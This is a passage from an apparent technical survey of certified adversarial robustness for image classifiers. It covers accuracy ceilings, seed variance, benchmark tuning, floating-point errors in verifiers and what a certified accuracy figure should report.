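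Zhang and Sun generalise this by spreading the label of each example over its whole perturbation set. They prove that the resulting distribution has a Bayes error at least as high as the original one, and derive an upper limit on certified accuracy from it. On an artificial two-dimensional dataset whose distribution they knew, the limit was 85.72% and a certified network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they calculated a limit of 67.49%. (This happens to equal the clean accuracy of the IBP network above, but the two figures have nothing to do with each other.)

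The AD-CERT student's 65.20% is 2.3 points below this ceiling. If the ceiling is correct, certified training has little left to gain at this radius, whatever the architecture or verifier. The ceiling also applies to robust accuracy. The PGD network's accuracy under attack is 72.41%, so a correct ceiling would mean that the attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 4.9% of the images.

The calculation for CIFAR-10 is much less certain than the theorem. Nobody knows the true distribution of the images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a small bump of probability around each known image and adding up the bumps. Because the images have 3,072 dimensions and each class has only a few thousand of them, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the width of the bumps. A network with a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% would refute the estimate but not the theorem.

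Mangal and colleagues argue instead that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. If inputs of different classes are always at least 2ε apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the one-dimensional example, removing all inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 raises the limit from 90% to 100%. They consider this separation realistic for image data, but agree that a trade-off is unavoidable without it. The two sides therefore disagree about how often photographs of different classes lie within 2ε of each other.

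Zhang and Sun respond to the claim that real classes are well separated by pointing out that taking or compressing a photograph loses information. They also cite a project in which human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on over a third of them. This is good evidence that some labels are uncertain, but weak evidence for a ceiling as low as 67.49%, because an image counts as disputed even if only one annotator out of many chose another class. Even if a dataset is perfectly separated and a robust classifier exists, training may not find it.

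### Perturbations outside the certified set

Every metric in the comparison depends on a chosen perturbation set, which may exclude some small changes. For example, a certificate for an L-infinity radius of 2/255 does not cover a change of three brightness levels in a single colour value.

Cullen and colleagues give a general rule for converting between norms. If a certificate guarantees a radius of r_p in the L_p norm, it also rules out attacks in the L_q norm up to

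$$r_q = r_p \cdot \min\big(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\ 1\big),$$

where d is the number of input values. An L2 certificate therefore also covers small L-infinity changes. In the other direction, an L-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees only an L2 radius of 2/255, although the set contains some images that are 55 times as far away. An attacker who is free to choose the norm can look for adversarial examples where the certificate gives no protection.

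Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels by large amounts, so an ordinary norm certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate also doesn't cover backdoors planted during training or attempts to steal a model.

Mao and colleagues tested whether certified MNIST networks are also more accurate on corrupted digits when they were not trained on those corruptions. They used 15 corruptions and compared accuracy on the corrupted digits with clean accuracy. Certified training helped greatly with some corruptions, such as reducing a digit to its edges, but did badly when the brightness changed. Adversarial training did better on digits with added stripes. How the networks ranked by certified accuracy was not strongly related to how they ranked on corrupted digits, so certified accuracy cannot replace testing on the corruptions a system will meet.

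### From the test set to new inputs

According to Mangal and colleagues, a network's certified accuracy on the original distribution is a lower bound on its accuracy on new images that an adversary has each altered by at most ε. This holds if the classes are separated as described above and no such change alters an image's true label.

An altered image has the same true label as the original, so the network is right if it still predicts that label. It does so at least as often as it would against the most damaging change to each image. Even that change can't make the network wrong on an image that is correctly classified and certified. Accuracy on the altered images is therefore guaranteed to be at least as high as certified accuracy, but not guaranteed to be as high as attack accuracy.

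Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates certified accuracy on the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from 10,000 random images is within about 1.4 points of the true value with 95% confidence. MTL-IBP's 64.41% would therefore support a claim of about 63% on new images from the same source as the test images, but not on photographs from a different camera or country.

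The guarantee also fails if the true label can change inside the perturbation set. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the classifier switches from A to B at 0.45. The input 0.52 then counts as certified because the classifier labels every neighbour B, but the neighbour at 0.48 belongs to class A. Zhang and Sun recalculated accuracy by sampling neighbours and counting an image as correct only if the prediction matched each neighbour's own label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. On the two-dimensional dataset, it fell from 84.24% to almost zero, because the classes overlap so much that a large enough sample of neighbours nearly always includes one with the other label. Such a strict standard may have little practical use, and Zhang and Sun suggest that the robustness requirement may need rethinking.

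### What a certificate means in use

A deployed model's inputs have no labels, so its certificates show only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues stress that certificates also do not show whether an attacker has already altered the image, because a verifier can certify adversarial examples too.

Suppose the network recognises a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes the photograph by 4/255 so that the prediction becomes "dog". A verifier may certify the altered image as "dog" at 2/255, but not at 4/255, because the perturbation set then includes the original photograph, which the network classifies as "cat".

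Mangal and colleagues emphasise the guarantee that a certified prediction matches the prediction for the original image if the attacker stays within the certified radius. The system can reject any input it fails to certify or pass it to a person. Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that a deployer does not know the attacker's limit and that the original prediction may have been wrong.

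An attacker can move a robust image towards the edge of its safe region, where the prediction is still correct but such a check fails. The share of attacked images that pass the check can therefore differ from the certified accuracy at the same radius. An image is certain to pass at radius ε after any change of up to ε only if its prediction is stable over a radius of 2ε. A deployer who wants to know how often the system will keep working under attack should therefore look at certified accuracy at twice the radius.

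### Whether norm-ball certificates are worth having

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may at present provide "more security theater than actual security". Users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards, while the certified radii are often so small that an attacker can exceed them with a change nobody notices. Publishing an image's certified radius can even help an attacker, who can then skip the region where no adversarial example exists. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

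Mangal and colleagues defend certification as a minimum requirement, because a network that fails under tiny pixel changes is not ready for security-critical work, even if passing that test does not rule out other dangers. They also argue that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person". A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks, and the proof would then be worthless. Norms are crude, but a proof based on them also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers have also extended the same methods to rotations.

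Both sides agree that a certificate covers only the stated perturbations, but they disagree about whether people will use it sensibly. Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that overconfidence is likely to cancel the benefit. They support this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can turn into advertising, and present no cases in which a certified model led someone to drop other defences. Their advice on presentation is sound even if this prediction is wrong, because the examples above show how easily a reader could mistake a certificate for a statement about correctness.

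Mangal and colleagues also acknowledge that few developers have adopted certified defences. They think certification is mainly useful when the network has been trained for it, partly because checks on a deployed network have to be fast. A camera system that had to answer within a fraction of a second might have time only for IBP, which certifies hardly any images for the MTL-IBP network. The network trained with plain IBP would then be the better choice, even though its certified accuracy is lower under a stronger verifier.

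## Checking and reporting a certified accuracy figure

A published certified accuracy usually comes from one trained network and one set of test images. Other images or another random seed would have given a different number, and researchers often train many networks and choose which to report after seeing the results. The proofs can also be wrong, because verifiers can have bugs and computers round numbers. A reader who sees a claimed improvement of one percentage point needs to know which of these effects could have produced it.

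### Sampling error

If an evaluator certifies a share p of n randomly chosen test images, the 95% interval for certified accuracy on the whole distribution is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a certified accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Test images | Margin of error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | 57.0% to 63.0% |
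| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 59.0% to 61.0% |

Reducing the margin tenfold takes a hundred times as many images, and verification time grows in proportion. The formula fails when p is close to 0 or 1. When none of ten attempts produces a proof, as with the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula gives a margin of zero. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

A comparison of two networks on the same images is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because the images on which they agree cancel out. Suppose that the verifier certifies b images only for the first network and c images only for the second. Their certified accuracies differ by (b − c)/n, with a margin of about

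$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 0.80 percentage points more images for MTL-IBP than for SABR. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be 1.33 points, and the lead could be chance. But they were tested on the same 10,000 images, and all six of the study's certified networks had the same outcome on 6,661 of them. These two can therefore disagree on at most 3,339 images, which limits the margin of error to 1.13 points. If they disagree on only 1,000, it is 0.62 points and the lead is statistically significant. Readers can calculate the actual margin only if the evaluator publishes the outcome for each image.

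### Random seeds

A sampling interval describes one set of weights. Retraining with a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the images, which produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. They stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that classified photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost.

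| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The clean accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, and the spread in their certified results at radius 0.007 was about 500 times as large. The certified results of the best and worst networks differed by up to 83 points.

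The verifier could prove much more about some of the MNIST networks than about others, and the small number of images does not explain the difference. Sampling 100 images would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, and every network was tested on the same images. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and found that the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6%. Without attack accuracies for the same networks, however, one cannot tell whether they differed in robustness or only in how easy they were to verify.

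The choice of radius makes the spread between networks look large. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified share falls by about 30 percentage points for every 0.001 added to the radius. If one network's curve drops at a radius 0.001 larger than another's, their results at 0.007 may differ by about 30 points, although the radii they can withstand differ by only a seventh.

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers reports a confidence interval, and Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing. Their criticism of the reporting is fair, but the figures are not directly comparable because their networks went through ordinary training, while the papers propose ways of making networks certifiable. Researchers also usually certify MNIST networks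 at radii of 0.1 or 0.3, 14 and 43 times as large as 0.007.

Networks trained for certification vary much less. Mao and colleagues trained each of their six methods with three seeds on five combinations of dataset and radius. The standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.68 points. Kaulen and colleagues, who also used three seeds, found a maximum of 0.5 points. Certified training may reduce the spread because, unlike ordinary training, it optimises a bound on the property that the verifier checks.

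A spread of half a point can still change a ranking when the methods are close. These are the certified accuracies that Mao and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Main run | Mean of three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41% | 35.23% | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34% | 34.97% | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28% | 34.99% | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25% | 34.89% | 0.40 |
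| STAPS | 35.11% | 35.32% | 0.25 |

STAPS ranks last of these five in the main run but first on average. At 2/255, averaging over the seeds reduces MTL-IBP's lead over SABR from 0.80 points to 0.38, which is too small to establish that one method is better. So a significant difference between two networks on the same images is not enough to show that one training method beats another.

Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they observed. This threshold is too lenient for comparing single runs. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and 95% of chance differences will fall within 1.4 points. Three seeds also give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If results are normally distributed, a measured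 value of 0.37 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 2.3.

The remedy is to train with several seeds and report the mean and standard deviation. Each extra seed requires another training run and another full certification, although the extra networks could be certified with a shorter time limit per image. Kaulen and colleagues point out that training on graphics processors can give noticeably different networks even with the same seed.

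A developer might prefer to train ten networks and deploy the best one, since a certificate applies to a particular network and not to a training method. Le and Cao object that this treats the seed as another setting to tune, and that a lucky network may not stay ahead on new images. On the Mars photographs, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves of the images was as low as 31.1%. This is weak evidence, because each half had only 50 images, giving a sampling error of about 7 points, and a correlation from ten networks is itself very uncertain. On MNIST, the lucky networks stayed ahead. Choosing the best seed is reasonable for deployment if the developer reports certified accuracy on images that weren't used to choose it, but using the best seed to represent a training method is misleading.

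### Tuning and published baselines

According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers on certified training trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Many papers also copied the results of older methods from earlier publications, even though the verifiers and time limits differed.

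A larger problem is that researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified accuracy of plain IBP was 93.10%. Mao and colleagues got 93.18% with the same settings in their own code, and 93.80% after tuning the settings. Most of the gain seems to come from tuning, although they warn that the effects of code and settings cannot be fully separated, because their corrections to the code also allowed settings that were impossible before.

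The advantage of newer methods over IBP shrank when Mao and colleagues tuned every method. In the published results, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best method's in relative terms. After tuning, it was 2.48% higher. In absolute terms, the lead fell from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15, or 15 test images.

Some of the published code also had faults in batch normalisation. When a batch of images is too large for the processor's memory, a program can split it into parts and add up their gradients. Mao and colleagues found code that normalised each part with its own statistics, so the training depended on the size of the parts as well as the batch size. They computed the statistics from the full batch instead. Such a fault is hard to discover from a paper because it appears only in the code.

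Differences between programs can reverse a ranking of training methods. Mao and colleagues trained a smaller, five-layer network with their own code and with the older code behind MTL-IBP, using settings tuned for the usual seven-layer network. Certified accuracy with the older code was 91.45% for MTL-IBP, 90.87% for SABR and 81.81% for IBP. With the new code, it was 92.49% for MTL-IBP, 92.62% for SABR and 92.88% for IBP. IBP moved from almost ten points behind MTL-IBP to slightly ahead of it.

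### Comparing trade-offs instead of single networks

Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A researcher who reports one network per method must choose a point on that trade-off, and the choice can determine which method looks better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole trade-off fronts. The table compares some of their networks with the single networks of Mao and colleagues, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it.

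| Dataset and radius | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |

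Mao and colleagues report that MTL-IBP beats SABR in both clean and certified accuracy on both datasets. In the newer results, SABR has the higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the higher certified accuracy, so the better choice depends on which accuracy matters more to the user. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's remaining lead of 0.4 points in certified accuracy is within the variation between seeds.

SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose by 7.9 points and its clean accuracy by 10. Mao and colleagues built their benchmark to correct poor tuning, but SABR still had much room for improvement. CROWN-IBP also improved by several points on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues attribute this partly to a gradual transition from the clean loss to the certified loss, which later researchers had dropped as unnecessary. Anyone who claims that one method is better than another should therefore report how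 much each was tuned.

The search that produced the new fronts trained each combination of settings only once, so a network could appear on a front because of a lucky run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks with three seeds and averaged the results, some networks beat others on both accuracies, which cannot happen on a true front.

The search also compared its candidates on the test images. If 300 combinations of settings were equally good and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would appear about 1.4 points better than it is. In practice, the settings differ in quality, so the overestimate may be smaller, but it grows with the number of combinations. This may partly explain why Kaulen and colleagues got worse trade-offs when they tuned on held-out images.

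A sounder procedure is to tune every method on held-out training images with the same number of attempts, retrain with the chosen settings and new seeds, and use the test images only for the final certification.

### Errors in the proofs

A verifier whose mathematics is correct can still be unsound when run on a computer, because the mathematics usually assumes exact numbers. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

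A network's scores can depend on the software and processor that compute them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers prove properties of an idealised, full-precision network when they should prove properties of the network in use.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this mismatch into an attack. They used MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on PGD-trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The attack has three steps:

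1. Start from an image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the verifier can only just certify it. Darkening it by less than another ten-millionth of the original brightness makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation set where the margin is smallest. This margin is positive but tiny.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, staying inside the perturbation set, until rounding errors push the margin below zero.

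Such borderline images exist for almost any network. If one gradually changes a robustly classified image into a misclassified one, the smallest margin in its perturbation set changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through every tiny positive value. Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for each of five ways the PyTorch library computes a convolution, but they had to search separately for each because the rounding errors differ.

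They also examined attackers who can supply the network itself, for example by submitting a model to a company that accepts only verified ones. They chose weights that made the incomplete verifier CROWN certify a network that was not robust.

Rounding should rarely affect a certified accuracy measured on ordinary images. If the smallest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly between −5 and 5, and rounding errors were at most 0.0001, only 0.2 images on average would have a margin close enough to zero to put the verdict in doubt. The attack is a greater threat to a deployed system that relies on certificates, because an adversary can choose the images.

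Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc fixes such as adjusting a verifier's parameters. Requiring every margin to exceed a small threshold, for example, is safe only if someone has proved that the rounding errors of both the verifier and the network stay below it. Some verifiers account for these errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but only for simple ways of computing a layer. Another solution is to use quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

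Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues (2025) in which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. The benchmark deliberately targets floating-point problems, so this figure does not estimate how many certificates are wrong in an ordinary evaluation. Le and Cao also cite *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) for the finding that the same verification can give different results on different hardware because of rounding.

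### Testing a verifier

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the competition's scoring rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct verdict earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 93.75% of the time. Verdicts were difficult to judge because the organisers generally did not know the correct answers in advance. If one tool reported a proof and another reported a violation, the tool reporting the violation had to produce a counterexample.

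Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the permitted set, to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Under the new rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with a fixed version of one program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the program used to run the network.

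These rules expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) solves this problem by planting counterexamples in advance. It trains networks to misclassify particular points while classifying most other inputs correctly and robustly, so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find the planted points. The collection has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. VNN-COMP 2025 included a set of such problems, all with known counterexamples, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. A verifier that runs out of time also passes, but that is little evidence that it is sound.

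Evaluators can run simpler checks on their own networks. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the resulting values stay inside the bounds it computed. A value clearly outside them shows that something is wrong with the verifier. An evaluator can also attack every certified image again, using the same software and processor as the deployed network. A single confirmed adversarial example inside the perturbation set refutes that image's certificate and casts doubt on the others.

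### Reproducing a published result

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 32.0% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Two years later, Xu and colleagues left this result out of their comparison because two other groups could not reproduce it. They trained an IBP network with the same architecture and certification procedure as their own method and obtained 24.9%. Their method reached 29.8%, the best result in their table, but it would have ranked second if they had included the published IBP figure.

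Later researchers exceeded 32.0% with IBP:

| Source of the IBP result | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 47.8% | 24.9% |
| Shi and colleagues (2021), as cited by Mao and colleagues | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| Mao and colleagues | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |

Shi and colleagues had changed the initial weights, added a penalty that keeps neurons from becoming unbalanced, and placed batch normalisation before every ReLU. The later groups adopted these changes. Their results show that IBP can exceed 32.0% at this radius and that 24.9% was a poor estimate of what it could achieve, but they do not show that the original settings produced 32.0%. A failed reproduction may mean that the original result was wrong or that the second group lacked an important detail.

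Reproduction is inexact even when the settings are public. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own code and described the differences as negligible. But for MTL-IBP at 8/255, they measured a certified accuracy of 32.33% under an incomplete verifier, compared with the published 34.64%. The 2.3-point gap is well above the half point they treat as significant elsewhere. Clean accuracy was one point higher, so the retrained network may have traded some certified accuracy for clean accuracy.

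A single percentage combines two claims, that the network's certificates are correct and that the training method reliably produces such networks. Publishing the trained weights lets anyone check the certificates by running another verifier on the same network, without repeating the training. Standard file formats make this easier, and the competition requires one for networks and another for the properties to prove. Checking the training method's reliability requires the code, the settings and several seeds.

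### What to report

An evaluator who publishes a certified accuracy should state:

- the norm, the radius on the original pixel scale, and any limits on pixel values
- how many test images there were, how the evaluator chose them, and the 95% interval
- how many images the network misclassified, how many an attack broke, how many the verifier certified and how many remained undecided
- the verifier and its version, settings, time limit, numerical precision and hardware
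- for randomised smoothing, the noise level, the number of samples and the permitted error probability
- the number of training seeds, with the mean and standard deviation, and how the evaluator chose any single network
- which images the evaluator used for tuning, and how many combinations of settings each method received
- for a comparison of methods, clean and certified accuracy at several points on the trade-off
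- what checks the evaluator ran for false proofs
- where to find the weights, the code and the outcome for each image
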